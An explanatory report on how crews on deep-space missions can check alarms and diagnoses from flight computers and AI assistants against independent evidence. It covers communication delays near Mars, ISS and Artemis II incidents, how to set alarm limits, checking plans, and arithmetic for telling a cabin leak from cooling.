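# Cross-checking an unreliable onboard computer on crewed deep-space missions

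## Why a crew far from Earth must check its own computer

Astronauts learn most of what they know about their spacecraft's condition from its computers. Sensors measure pressures, temperatures and voltages, software turns the measurements into displays and alarms, and the crew acts on them. Cross-checking means testing a computer's report, which may be a reading, an alarm, a diagnosis or a recommendation, against evidence that does not depend on the same equipment.

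Specialists on the ground do most of this checking for the crew of the International Space Station (ISS), a few hundred kilometres above Earth, and can talk with the crew as they work. Near Mars, live conversation is impossible. The ground can still help with less urgent problems, but the crew will have to judge for itself whether an urgent alarm is true.

The report may come from the flight computer or an AI assistant. The flight computer is a conventional machine that controls the vehicle, and it is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same outputs. An AI assistant is a learned model, often a language model, that interprets data, diagnoses faults or recommends actions.

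### Delay, blackout and the way home

McBrayer, Chai and Judd, in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, computed radio delays for four possible routes for a crew leaving Earth in 2039. On all four, the one-way delay peaks at 21 to 22 minutes, between 400 and 500 days into the mission, and stays at about 15 minutes or more while the crew is at Mars. A question and its answer take twice as long, so at worst the crew waits about 44 minutes, even if the ground replies immediately.

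A crew at Mars loses contact with Earth roughly every 26 months, when the Sun comes between the two planets during solar conjunction. The Sun's charged particles scramble signals that pass close to it, so the link can fail even when the Sun does not cover Mars. The length of the outage depends on how close to the Sun a radio's signal can pass before it fails. On average, a link that fails within 1 degree of the Sun is down for about 3 days, one that fails within 2 degrees for about 12, and one that fails within 10 degrees for about 67. Howard and Seibert, in *Lagrange Based Options for Relay Satellites to Eliminate Earth Mars Communications Outages*, put the longest outage at 78 days and note that the systems with the highest bandwidth are affected most.

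With a 2-degree limit, McBrayer and colleagues found one long break in contact in every mission they examined. Crews who stay at Mars for a year or more lose contact for about 13 days during the stay. Crews who stay only a month or two lose it for 20 or 21 days on the way home, when satellites around Mars have also lost contact and cannot relay signals. Controllers of robotic probes stop sending commands during conjunction, and in 2023 NASA expected to hear nothing from its Mars fleet for two days, but a crew cannot go into standby. A relay satellite on Earth's orbit, far ahead of the planet or far behind it, could close the gap, though signals would take about five minutes longer each way.

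The crew also cannot count on spare parts or a quick return. *From Space to Street* (Vera, 2025) describes a mission of about three years with no resupply in transit. After the first three or four weeks, getting back takes about a year. The crew therefore cannot replace a spare in transit if they use it up on a false diagnosis, and they must continue the trip with any real fault they dismiss.

### What the ground supplies now

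Vera counts about 70 flight controllers who look after the station across three daily shifts. They cover 22 disciplines and have about 660 years of console experience between them. Their support includes the Mission Evaluation Room, where more than 30 engineers who know the hardware work on faults. The people at one engineering meeting had 747 years of relevant experience, an average of 17 years each. Parisi, McTigue and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, put the whole daytime network at more than 80 people. NASA's plans for Mars assume a crew of about four.

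Both the specialists and the data they use to investigate faults are on the ground. *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration* (Wu and Vera, 2019) reports that the station's networks carry 400,000 signals from 350,000 sensors, but the engineering data needed to investigate a fault are not on board, and the crew has no access to them. The paper also cites an analysis that divided the station's decision-making into 14 functions. Mission control performed 11 alone, and the crew handled the other three in communication with controllers.

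A fault in 2013 shows what this support involves. A pump in one of the station's cooling loops shut down automatically, and about 30 alarms sounded. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the response. One controller restarted the loop while others worked out which equipment could safely go without cooling. Half an hour later the loop was still too cold, and the team began testing a valve while engineers searched manufacturing records that existed only on the ground. The work continued around the clock for 12 days and ended with a spacewalk to replace the pump module.

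The same researchers then replayed the first two hours with a one-way communication delay of 20 minutes. Two astronauts would have to restart the pump, one acting and one watching for mistakes, while the other two decided what to switch off. When the restart failed to fix the problem, the crew would have to test the valve too, because controllers would not risk sending commands to a vehicle whose present state they could not see. Written procedures, which Vera describes as "one failure deep", would only partly help the crew.

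That replay is a projection, and there is little experimental work to compare it with. In their 2024 review, Parisi and colleagues found 22 usable papers among 117 on communication delay. Four of these tested problem-solving under a Mars-like delay, all with a one-way delay of five minutes rather than 22 minutes.

### How often an urgent fault occurs

Apollo missions lasted less than two weeks and averaged three significant incidents each. For the ISS, Vera gives an average of 1.7 vehicle incidents a year that needed urgent diagnosis. Class 2 alarms are more common, at 2.4 a month, or about 29 a year. These alarms mean the crew or the ground must act immediately to prevent injury, death or damage to the station.

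At the station's average rates, a three-year voyage would have about five urgent incidents and nearly 90 Class 2 alarms. If incidents occur at random, the chance of one during the conjunction blackout is about 6 per cent if the blackout lasts 13 days and 9 per cent if it lasts 21. The crew should expect one or two Class 2 alarms during a blackout of either length.

These numbers are rough. The station is far larger than any planned Mars ship and has more parts to fail, but it has also had decades to shed its early defects. Wu and Vera report that more than 65 per cent of the station's high-priority faults came between 2000 and 2006, and that in the first years the chance of at least one in any 30 days was above 60 per cent. A Mars ship may spend its whole voyage in its own early period, unless it first spends years near Earth.

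Class 2 alarms outnumber urgent incidents by about 17 to 1. This ratio doesn't measure false alarms, since one fault can set off dozens of alarms, as the cooling pump did. But a crew will evidently see many alarms for each one that needs investigating, and it has to tell them apart.

### One report, from sensor to display

A space station's crew might get a warning that poisonous ammonia has leaked into the cabin. The station's outer cooling loops carry ammonia, and heat exchangers keep it apart from the water loops inside.

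The computer's report to the crew begins at a sensor, which turns a physical quantity such as pressure into an electrical signal. If the sensor has drifted or stuck, it gives a bad reading, and the crew can get a false warning even if every later stage works perfectly.

Next, a box called a data unit gathers signals from many sensors and passes them to the computers. On Orion, the NASA capsule that took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, all sensor data pass through eight such units, according to NASA's *Avionics and Software*. A fault in one of these units corrupts a reading that was good when it left the sensor.

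On 14 January 2015, an alarm on the ISS indicated ammonia in the Node 2 module. Software stopped the ventilation, and the crew sheltered in the Russian segment. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) describes how controllers on the ground resolved the problem. The other signs that a real leak should have produced were missing, and the controllers traced the alarm to a data unit. Switching the unit off and on cleared the alarm, and air measurements found no ammonia.

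The data unit sends the reading to the flight computer, which compares it with limits that engineers have set and raises an alarm if the reading is outside them. If the software holds the wrong limit or has a flaw in its logic, the computer can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem even when the data are accurate.

An AI assistant, if the vehicle has one, uses the output of all these stages. It might combine the alarm with the recent behaviour of the cooling loop and a passage from a manual, then display a message that a leak is likely and the crew should leave the module. The assistant may misinterpret the numbers and give a wrong diagnosis even when all of them are right. It may also start from numbers that are already false. In 2015, an assistant that drew only on the faulty data unit would have had the same bad evidence as the alarm, so its agreement with the alarm would have added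 no evidence of a leak.

The crew sees only the computer's final message. A stuck sensor, a faulty data unit, a software flaw and a mistaken diagnosis can all produce the same leak warning, and the crew cannot tell from its wording which of them is responsible or whether the leak is real.

### Terms for faults and checks

A *fault containment region* is a set of components that a single fault can affect together, for example because they share power or a processor. Two temperature sensors that report through the same card in a data unit are in the same region, because a failure of that card can corrupt both readings.

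A *common-cause failure* is one event or design defect that causes several supposedly separate parts to fail at once. Orion's four main flight computer modules share a program, so a mistake in it could disable all four. To guard against this, Orion also carries a different computer with independently developed software.

An *independent check* tests a report using a method that would be unaffected by any fault that made the report wrong. A hand-held ammonia detector with its own battery and screen would have been such a check in 2015, because its readings would not have passed through the faulty data unit.

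A computer has *integrity* if its output is always either correct or recognisably wrong. Each of Orion's modules continually compares its own internal operations and stops all output if they differ, so the spacecraft receives nothing from that module rather than a command that might be false.

*Availability* means that an output is there when needed. An Orion module that has stopped its output is unavailable until it restarts and rejoins the others, which takes up to 22 seconds.

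The Orion module gives up some availability to protect integrity, which is acceptable because three other modules keep running. An AI assistant, by contrast, tends to favor availability over integrity.

### Why the AI assistant is a different kind of machine

Orion's primary flight computers run more than 750,000 lines of code. A reviewer who wants to know why an alarm sounds can find the lines that compare the reading with the limit and check them against what the engineers intended. NASA also tests the software in several laboratories, under normal and abnormal conditions. The software may still have flaws, and the backup computer is there in case it does. But a mistake in the software is in specific lines of code, which engineers can correct once they find them.

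A language model has no such lines. The one that Lopez-Francos and colleagues used for dialogue in a laboratory prototype has about 26 billion parameters, which are numbers that a training process adjusted until the model's output fitted its examples. No single parameter holds a rule such as "above this level of ammonia, evacuate". Researchers can study parts of such a model, but nobody can read off its complete set of rules and check them. Testers can pose cases, record the answers and count the mistakes. A good score is evidence about cases like the ones in the test, but a serious emergency may not resemble them. Nobody can therefore fully audit an AI assistant, but it does not follow that the assistant is wrong more often than the flight computer or a tired astronaut.

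A wrong answer from a language model also looks much like a right one. Bensch, Bensch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Reliable Offline Personal AI Assistant for Long Duration Spaceflight*, give the example of an astronaut on a spacewalk who asks how to repair a component. If the model's training data lack the current manual, it may generate plausible but incorrect steps, worded as confidently as correct ones. Such an assistant has high availability, because it nearly always gives an answer, but weak integrity, because it gives no warning when the answer is false. The astronaut needs another source, such as the manual itself, to find the mistake.

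### Crew assistants in late 2026

Orion can fly itself using the conventional software just described, and NASA's account of its avionics mentions no AI model. Journalists who claim that AI flies the capsule confuse automation with AI. FedScoop's *From space photography to mission readiness, NASA turns to AI to alleviate data influx* (2026) lists mission control and the cataloguing of images as other uses of AI around the agency's Moon missions.

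AI has had small roles on the ISS. The floating companion CIMON could talk with astronauts, but Bensch and colleagues describe its responses as predefined and inflexible. Stanford University (2025) reported a test in which a machine-learning model helped plan the movements of Astrobee, a free-flying robot. Neither was used to diagnose the vehicle's faults.

The most developed project for deep space is the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, which NASA and Google are building to help a designated crew member diagnose and treat illness when no doctor can answer in time. Kelly (2025), in *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space*, introduced it as a proof of concept. It was still a proof of concept in May 2026, when Le (2026), in *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology to Mitigate Exploration Medical Risk*, reported that it had guided ultrasound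 diagnosis during a simulated mission. The first version ran in Google's cloud, which a crew near Mars could not rely on. Red Hat, which supplies some of the software, describes a newer version that runs offline on a ground copy of a computer aboard the ISS.

Physicians have graded the assistant on simulated patients, much as they would grade a medical student. *NASA and Google developed an AI medical assistant to keep astronauts healthy* (Jacobs) reports diagnostic accuracy of 88 per cent for an ankle injury, 80 per cent for ear pain and 74 per cent for flank pain. These three complaints are a small sample of the medical problems a crew could face in three years. *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE) of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) Tool* (Nelson, Al and colleagues, 2025) reports that the assistant was weaker at recommending treatment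 than at diagnosis, with occasional lapses in complex cases.

Google and NASA are also developing a robot to go with it. The robot would fetch equipment and take simple ultrasound images under a crew member's direction, using models that run on small local computers, according to Infobae's *Google y la NASA desarrollan un robot que podría acompañar a los astronautas en sus viajes a Marte* (2026). TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor for use on future deep space missions* reports that in laboratory trials the robot found and moved a medical bag 85 per cent of the time.

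METIS, a project of researchers at the German Aerospace Center and the European Space Agency, monitors the vehicle's telemetry, compares anomalies with past cases and adjusts the mission plan. By 2024 its developers had tested parts of it on real data from Columbus, the European laboratory on the ISS. If METIS finds no suitable solution, it passes the problem to operators on the ground, so a Mars crew would get the least help with an urgent fault that had no precedent. Bensch and colleagues propose adding language models that show the source documents for each answer so that the crew can check it.

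The language model has a narrower role in the October 2026 prototype by Lopez-Francos and colleagues. It talks with the crew and proposes what to inspect next, while conventional programs keep the records, rank the possible causes and carry out any reset only once the crew approves it. The team tested the prototype on a version of the 2015 ammonia alarm, using a real robot and a simulated gas reading, and the sequence ran from alarm to recovery. They have not yet measured whether crews diagnose faults better with it.

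## Deciding before flight which reports to check, and how fast

A crew of four cannot investigate everything its computers report, and it should not have to work out during an alarm how long it can spend investigating. Engineers can settle much of this before launch. For each job the computer does, they can write down how much harm a failure would cause and how soon, and then decide whether anyone would have time to check.

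### Two questions about every function

NASA has a method for the first part of this work, called functional failure modes and effects analysis. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024) explains it for designers of avionics, the electronics that run a spacecraft. The designers list every function the avionics must perform, such as navigation, communication and life support. For each one, they ask what happens if the computer stops performing it or performs it wrongly.

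The guide calls the first case "loss" and the second "malfunction". Malfunction includes a correct action at the wrong time and an action that nobody commanded. Hodson and colleagues warn that some designers consider only mild failures such as loss, although engineers have seen more dangerous ones in practice. For a crew, malfunction is often worse because it is harder to notice. If the carbon dioxide display goes blank, the crew knows it must measure the gas some other way, but it has no reason to do so if the display shows a normal level while the gas builds up.

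The guide deals with conventional avionics, but the same two questions apply to an AI assistant. A crew that loses its assistant can go back to the manuals, but if they trust a wrong diagnosis, they may shut down healthy equipment and leave the real fault uncorrected. The analysis therefore needs separate rows for the assistant and the flight computer.

For each failure, the designers record the worst effect on the crew and mission, the time between the failure and that effect (the "time to effect"), and the phase of flight if it matters. In the guide's example, attitude control, which points the vehicle, malfunctions during docking. The worst effect is a collision that kills the crew, and the time to effect is less than a minute. The same malfunction in the middle of a long coast would usually leave more time.

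The designers leave out how likely each failure is because likelihood depends on the hardware and its backups, which this analysis is supposed to help them choose. If they dropped the docking row because a good controller rarely fails, they would be assuming the protection that the row is meant to show they need. NASA also requires the vehicle to survive a minimum number of failed components, so designers cannot argue that a part is too reliable to fail. They estimate likelihood later, in a separate reliability analysis of the chosen design.

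### How long a check can take

The time available for a check is the time to effect minus the time needed to complete the safe response:

*time for checking = time to effect − time to complete the safe response*

Suppose a failure will cause harm in 60 minutes and the crew needs 20 minutes to make the vehicle safe. They have 40 minutes to find out whether the report is true. If they still don't know by then, they must act as if it is. The 40 minutes start at the failure, so any delay before the alarm sounds leaves less time to check. If a question to Earth and its answer took the full 44 minutes, the answer would arrive too late to help.

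The table applies the formula to four cases. The docking time comes from the NASA guide. The time in the second row comes from Artemis II, whose crew received a cabin-leak warning 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn (Dobrijevic, *'Cabin leak suspected'*, 2026). The other times are assumptions to show the arithmetic.

| Report | Time to effect | Time for the safe response | Time for checking | Who or what checks |
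|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control is wrong during docking | Under 1 minute | Seconds (assumed) | Too short for a person to investigate | Redundant hardware, automatically |
| Cabin leak suspected before an engine burn | 15 minutes, until the burn | 5 minutes to call off the burn (assumed) | 10 minutes | The crew, and controllers if the ship is near Earth |
| Carbon dioxide is rising slowly | 6 hours (assumed) | 1 hour (assumed) | 5 hours, less the delay before the alarm | The crew first, then Earth |
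| Course correction is due in three days | 72 hours (assumed) | 2 hours to change or cancel it (assumed) | 70 hours | Earth, with the crew comparing results |

During docking, the vehicle has to mask a fault, which means using redundant parts to keep a wrong output from affecting anything else. For example, several computers might vote on each command so that the majority overrules a faulty one. The crew can check that all the redundant parts work before the approach begins.

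In the second case, even if the leak would take hours to hurt anyone, the burn sets the deadline, because once the engine has fired the crew may be on a path that takes much longer to get home. The plan should use whichever deadline comes first.

The carbon dioxide figure is based on a level that starts 3 millimetres of mercury (a unit of gas pressure) below the danger limit and rises by half a millimetre an hour. If specialists on Earth need an hour to consider each question, an exchange with them takes up to 104 minutes, so the crew could complete two exchanges in five hours.

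A course correction usually leaves plenty of time for checks, and sometimes it is best to skip the correction. Artemis II's main burn towards the Moon was so accurate that controllers cancelled the first of three planned corrections and combined it with the next, according to SpaceNews' *Artemis 2 in good shape cruising towards the moon*. The cancelled firing would have lasted eight seconds (*Smooth Sailing for Artemis Crew So Far*, 2026). A Mars crew could send its figures to Earth and wait for a separate calculation, unless the correction fell during the solar conjunction blackout.

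### How much checking an action deserves

Two reports may need different amounts of checking even when the crew has the same amount of time to respond, because some responses are easier to reverse than others. When the Artemis II cabin cooled to the mid-60s Fahrenheit, or about 18 °C, controllers turned on some heaters and adjusted the fans. If that had been a mistake, they could have reversed it within minutes and nobody would have been harmed. However, the crew cannot recover the propellant used in an engine burn, and correcting a bad burn uses even more.

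A plan could therefore require no check before a mild, reversible action, one independent check before a reversible action with serious consequences, and two checks by different methods before an irreversible action that puts lives at risk. For irreversible actions, the vehicle can add protection through two-step commanding, in which equipment acts only after a second command. Hodson and colleagues list this among the techniques that protect integrity. It prevents a single stray command from firing an engine, but it doesn't help if the crew sends both commands because of the same false report.

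The crew can also use a reversible response to gain time. In the 2015 ammonia alarm, the crew took shelter first, which gave controllers time to trace the fault. Once people are safe, the time to effect becomes the time they can stay where they are, so the crew can set a new, longer limit for checking. But the protected state can also be dangerous. If a fire alarm stops the cabin fans, for example, air also stops flowing through the equipment that removes carbon dioxide, so the crew cannot leave the fans off indefinitely.

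### Why combinations need their own rows

Two failures that are tolerable separately can be deadly together. A crew can ask Earth for its position if the navigation system fails, and can still navigate if the radio fails, but it can do neither if both fail. Hodson and colleagues report that this combination has nearly caused the loss of systems. The failures can happen at different times, as long as the second comes before the crew has recovered from the first.

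During any fault, flight controllers on the ground consider the "next-worst-outcome", which Vera lists alongside time to effect, common causes and confirming cues (separate signs that should be present if a report is true). A crew following a written procedure that allows for only one failure may reach a step that depends on something a second failure has disabled.

Twenty functions with two failure modes each need 40 rows for single failures, and covering every way two functions can fail together would add 760. Under NASA's guide, designers should consider combinations regardless of how many failures the vehicle must tolerate, because if a combination would have severe effects, the two functions may need to be in separate fault containment regions.

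A checking plan can sensibly start by pairing each function with the instrument that would check it, then pair the functions that rely on Earth with a loss of contact. Every row that names Earth as the checker needs a second version for the conjunction blackout.

### Where to set the alarm

Designers have to choose the limit at which each alarm sounds. Hodson and colleagues describe two goals, completeness, which means identifying every failed part, and correctness, which means never identifying a healthy one as failed. Failed and healthy parts can look alike, so designers usually have to favour one goal over the other. The system may switch off healthy parts until it has no spares left if they favour completeness, while a failed part may go on producing wrong outputs unnoticed if they favour correctness.

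Suppose the carbon dioxide sensor takes a reading every minute, and its random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 millimetres of mercury. A higher alarm limit gives fewer false alarms, but a real rise takes longer to reach it.

| Alarm limit above the normal level | False alarms from one sensor | Delay before a real rise sets off the alarm | Time left for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
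| 0.6 mm | About 2 a day | 72 minutes | 3 hours 48 minutes |
| 0.8 mm | 1 every 22 days | 96 minutes | 3 hours 24 minutes |
| 1.0 mm | 1 every 6.6 years | 120 minutes | 3 hours |

Raising the limit from 0.6 to 1.0 millimetres delays the alarm by 48 minutes and removes nearly all the false alarms. That delay is worthwhile for a gas that builds up over hours, but an alarm that late would be useless for a fault that kills in a minute. With a hundred sensors like this one, the middle setting would still produce four or five false alarms a day.

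Designers can often do better by making the computer wait for several high readings in a row. If the errors in successive readings are unrelated, requiring three readings in a row above the lowest limit cuts false alarms to about one in 770 years and adds only two minutes to the delay. This works only against random errors. A sensor that has drifted or stuck will give the same wrong value every minute, and the crew will need a different instrument to detect the fault.

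### Artemis II's alarms

Orion had never carried a crew before Artemis II, so its engineers had to set many alarm limits without knowing how the capsule would behave with people living in it. In the first days of the flight, the astronauts received caution and warning notices about issues that were insignificant or needed no action, SpaceNews reports. Howard Hu, NASA's Orion programme manager, said engineers and the flight operations team set the limits together, and "Sometimes we don't get it fully right." After the flight, NASA managers listed adjusting the propulsion system's warnings as work for the next mission, according to Soha's *Chạy đua tháo dỡ 286 linh kiện tàu Orion cho sứ mệnh*.

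In the video interview *Jeremy Hansen on Artemis II*, Hansen said that an alarm woke the crew almost every night and that they had to make sure everything was all right before going back to sleep. *Scare on the Moon* describes an alert during a sleep period that suggested a propellant leak. The crew studied the telemetry before acting and ruled out a leak. Mission commander Reid Wiseman concluded that patience is often the most important thing, which is good advice when the time to effect is long enough.

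A smoke alarm allows much less time for checking. Scientific American's *After their historic moon mission, NASA’s Artemis II astronauts say thank you* reports that a smoke detector went off on the second-to-last day of the mission and triggered an automatic shutdown of the ventilation. Hansen recalled that the fans stopped, the cabin went silent, and the crew moved around sniffing for the source of the smoke. Wiseman told reporters that it was tense for a few minutes until they had reconfigured things, according to Aerospace America.

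The vehicle acted first and the crew checked afterwards, which makes sense for a possible fire because fire spreads quickly and the crew can restart the fans. Their sense of smell was an independent check. According to O Liberal's *Comandante da missão Artemis II relata momento tenso da missão*, Wiseman did not say what had set off the alarm, so it can't be counted as a proven false alarm. He described the crew's general approach as assessing the machine, hearing from Houston and then deciding together. Orion was about 80,000 miles (130,000 kilometres) from Earth, so a radio signal took less than a second to reach Earth and return. Near Mars, the crew would have to search for the fire and decide what to do before Houston knew about the alarm.

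Frequent alarms that need no action can cause alarm fatigue, in which people respond to later alarms more slowly or stop taking them seriously. Hansen's account gives no sign of this. He said every alarm made him aware that the crew might not get home. But Artemis II lasted only about ten days. At the same rate, alarms would interrupt around 1,000 nights of a three-year voyage, and a tired crew is more likely to misjudge an alarm that matters. Engineers would surely adjust the worst limits long before then. They could also decide who has to wake up based on the time available for checking, so an alarm that leaves twelve hours could wait until morning.

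### A checking plan for one report

The plan below covers a carbon dioxide alarm while a ship is coasting to Mars. It uses the assumed figures from above and the rule of three high readings. A real plan would take its times from tests of the actual cabin and scrubber, the machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Report | The flight computer displays "Carbon dioxide high". |
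| Alarm limit | Three readings in a row, one minute apart, at least 0.6 mm above normal. |
| Function | Controlling carbon dioxide in the cabin. |
| If the computer stops performing it | The gas reaches the danger limit in about 6 hours. |
| If the computer performs it wrongly | The display may look normal while the gas builds up. A separate battery-powered monitor with its own alarm stays on at all times, because checks by hand would have to be less than 5 hours apart, day and night. |
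| Safe response | Start the spare scrubber. This takes 1 hour. The crew can reverse it, but it wears out a spare that nobody can replace in transit, so check first. |
| Time for checking | 3 hours 46 minutes from the alarm. |
| Who responds | One person wakes and begins. The others sleep unless the first check confirms the alarm. |
| First check, within 10 minutes | Read the separate monitor in two parts of the cabin. |
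| Second check, within 40 minutes | Read it again half an hour later. Divide the distance to the danger limit by the rate of rise, subtract 1 hour, and use the result as the new time for checking if it is shorter. |
| Earth | Send the readings immediately. Expect no answer for up to 44 minutes, plus the time specialists need. During a blackout, omit this step. |
| AI assistant | It may suggest causes. Its agreement does not count as a check if it uses data from the same sensor. |
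| Combined failures | If cabin fans or power have also failed, wake everyone and begin the safe response now. The spare scrubber needs both. |
| If the separate monitor reads normal both times | Treat the ship's sensor as suspect, leave the spare scrubber off and repeat the reading every hour. |
| If the time runs out | Start the spare scrubber, even if the cause is still unknown. |

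## Measuring without the computer: cabin air and navigation

The plan for the carbon dioxide alarm relies on a separate battery-powered monitor. If that monitor shares a weakness with the ship's sensor, both can be wrong in the same way, and the crew will take their agreement as proof that the reading is correct. Engineers therefore have to work out before flight how independent the two instruments are.

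### Finding what two readings share

For most instruments, the chain from sensor to screen has six links: the physical effect the sensor responds to, the power supply, the data unit, the software, the calibration reference, and the display. To test whether a second instrument is an independent check, engineers can list the six links for both instruments and mark any they share, since a fault in a shared link can spoil both readings.

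The table compares the cabin pressure display of an imaginary ship with three possible checks on it.

| Link | Mechanical gauge read by eye | Gas drawn from the supply tanks | Second pressure sensor on the same data unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical effect | Separate (a sealed metal capsule swells as pressure falls) | Separate (a meter measures gas leaving the tanks) | **Shared** |
| Power | None needed | **Shared** | **Shared** |
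| Data unit | None needed | Separate | **Shared** |
| Software | None needed | **Shared** | **Shared** |
| Calibration | **Shared**, if technicians used the same pressure standard | Separate | **Shared** |
| Display | Separate | **Shared** | **Shared** |

The stand-alone gauge is usually the best choice, because hardly any fault in the ship can affect it. Measuring a different physical quantity is the next best. That measurement still depends on the ship's power and screens, but not on the pressure sensor or its data unit. A second sensor on the same data path is the weakest check. It can reveal a stuck sensor, and flight computers often take the middle of three such readings for that reason. But it would have been little help in the 2015 ammonia alarm, when the data unit was at fault.

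That ranking assumes the reading is wrong. Sometimes the crew can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct reading, and then measuring a different quantity helps more than using a better gauge. For example, cabin pressure falls when the air cools, even if there is no leak. The mechanical gauge will confirm the fall, and a crew that doesn't also check the temperature will look for a leak that doesn't exist.

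Engineers cannot simply copy the marks from the ship's diagram of fault containment regions. Hodson and colleagues note that designers do not normally count data connections as shared hardware when they draw those regions, so two instruments in separate regions can still depend on the same data stream. Their definitions also concentrate on physical faults such as wear and radiation damage, so calibration mistakes and software errors each need their own line in the test.

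The spare instrument can be broken too. Hodson and colleagues use the term "latent fault" for a fault that has not yet caused a failure, such as a stuck bit in a part of memory that nothing uses. A gauge with a cracked capsule could lie in a locker for a year in the same condition. If the crew reads it once a week while everything is normal, they will find the crack early, and they will also learn how far the gauge usually differs from the display. Without that history, a difference of 200 pascals during an alarm could mean anything. (A pascal is the standard unit of pressure, and air at sea level is at about 101,300.)

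### The Artemis II leak warning

On 2 April 2026, the second day of Artemis II, Orion was falling back towards Earth along an elongated orbit. Its main engine was due to fire near the low point, about 115 miles (185 kilometres) up, and send the crew to the Moon. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026) gives the planned time as 7:49 p.m. Eastern. Shortly before that, the crew received a warning of a possible cabin leak.

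Folhapress' *Mensagem de alerta causou 'pequena surpresa' a astronautas da Artemis 2* (2026) reports an interview Jeremy Hansen gave during the flight. He said the warning came less than 20 minutes before the burn, and he wondered whether the crew would have to cancel it, start putting on their spacesuits and work out how to get home within a day. He and Reid Wiseman had used a mock-up of the capsule to practise for a leak, as a photograph in the Canadian Space Agency's *Artemis II astronauts simulate cabin leak* (2025) shows. Victor Glover, the pilot, later said the warning came about 15 minutes before the burn. He told an audience in October that they might have lost the burn if the warning had come five minutes later, according to Dobrijevic.

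The warning came before the burn. Both astronauts place it there, and the choice they describe, between going to the Moon and going home, was only open until then. Aviation Week's *Artemis II Crew Conducts Translunar Injection Maneuver* (2026), reported from mission control in Houston, also calls it a "pre-ignition" warning. Some news reports wrongly place it after the burn. Glavred's *Жахливе попередження*, which credits the Daily Mail, puts it 20 minutes after the engine fired, and Okaz puts it after the crew had passed the "point of no return". Glavred's 20 minutes may be a garbled version of Hansen's remark.

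At a NASA briefing after the burn that day, flight director Judd Frieling called the warning a "false indication" and said, "We quickly knew that there was no leak" (Harker, 2026, *Artemis II astronauts received terrifying warning message*). Harker also reports that ground controllers had found the capsule's pressure stable. According to Hansen, Houston confirmed good cabin pressure and the crew saw the same on board. Notebookcheck reports that temperatures were also normal. Aviation Week says controllers quickly identified a likely cause, an air recirculation operation that followed a period of crew exercise. The engine fired on time and ran for 5 minutes 50 seconds.

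The agreement between Houston and the crew is weaker evidence than it sounds, because controllers on the ground read numbers that Orion sends them. A pressure sensor stuck at a normal value could have misled both groups during a real leak. The harmless cause considerably strengthens the case that there was no leak, because it explains both the warning and the normal pressure. Orion also flew for eight more days without a leak.

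Engineers will adjust the conservative alarm limits of the cabin's environmental sensors for Artemis III, according to *As Artemis II zooms to the Moon* (2026). Better limits will help, but a crew about to fire its engine near Mars could still get this warning. The crew would have to find out for itself whether air was escaping, because an answer from Houston could not arrive before the burn.

### Telling a leak from a cooler cabin

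To measure a cabin air leak without the computer, the crew needs a pressure gauge, a thermometer and a clock. The numbers below are illustrative and are for a cabin holding 20 cubic metres of air, close to Orion's volume, at sea-level pressure and 22 °C, with a round hole 1 millimetre across.

With a vacuum outside, air passes through a small hole at the speed of sound, and the rate of loss depends only on the hole and the air inside:

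*rate of pressure fall = 0.685 × C × A × P × √(R × T) ÷ V*

*A* is the area of the hole (7.85 × 10⁻⁷ square metres), *P* the cabin pressure (101,300 pascals), *T* the temperature in kelvin (295), *V* the volume of air (20 cubic metres) and *R* the gas constant for air (287 joules per kilogram per kelvin). The number 0.685 follows from the properties of air. *C* accounts for the jet narrowing as it passes through the hole, and 0.85 is a reasonable value. With these values, the cabin pressure falls by 0.67 pascals a second, or about 40 pascals a minute.

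Cooling lowers the pressure of a sealed cabin as well:

*change in pressure = P × change in temperature ÷ T*

If the air cools by 2 kelvin (2 °C), the pressure falls by 101,300 × 2 ÷ 295, or about 690 pascals. The hole would take 17 minutes to cause the same drop.

To separate the two effects, the crew converts each pressure reading to what it would be at the starting temperature:

*corrected pressure = measured pressure × starting temperature ÷ present temperature*

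Both temperatures must be in kelvin. The corrected pressure falls only if the cabin has lost gas. Here are three cabins, each of which started at 101,300 pascals and 22 °C half an hour ago:

| Cabin | Pressure now | Temperature now | Fall on the gauge | Corrected pressure | Gas lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed, but cooling | 100,610 Pa | 20 °C | 690 Pa | 101,300 Pa | None |
| 1 mm hole, steady temperature | 100,100 Pa | 22 °C | 1,200 Pa | 100,100 Pa | 1.2 per cent |
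| 1 mm hole, warming | 100,780 Pa | 24 °C | 520 Pa | 100,100 Pa | 1.2 per cent |

A sealed cabin that cools can lose more pressure than a leaking cabin that warms, so a crew with only a pressure gauge could mistake the sealed cabin for the leaking one. During Artemis II the cabin cooled to about 18 °C. If it had started at 22 °C, that cooling alone would have lowered a sealed cabin's pressure by nearly 1,400 pascals, as much as a 1-millimetre hole would in 34 minutes.

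Moisture has a similar effect. Exercising astronauts warm the air and add water vapour to it. When the ship's equipment cools the air and condenses the vapour, the pressure drops. At 22 °C, a fall in relative humidity from 60 to 40 per cent lowers the pressure by about 530 pascals. Something like this may have happened on Artemis II, though Aviation Week's account doesn't describe the mechanism.

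The crew's breathing also lowers the cabin pressure. Four people use about 3.3 kilograms of oxygen a day, and the scrubber removes the carbon dioxide they breathe out. The crew should shut off the gas supply during the leak test. The pressure in a 20-cubic-metre cabin will then fall by nearly 9 pascals a minute even without a leak, and they have to subtract this from the drop they measure.

The test takes longer for smaller holes. Suppose the gauge has a typical random error of 50 pascals and the thermometer one of 0.1 kelvin. A difference of less than about 250 pascals between two corrected readings could then be chance. A 1-millimetre hole would lower the pressure by that much in a little over six minutes, which just fits within the ten minutes assumed earlier for checking the Artemis II warning. A half-millimetre hole has a quarter of the area, so it would take 25 minutes, and it would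 lower the pressure barely faster than the crew's breathing does.

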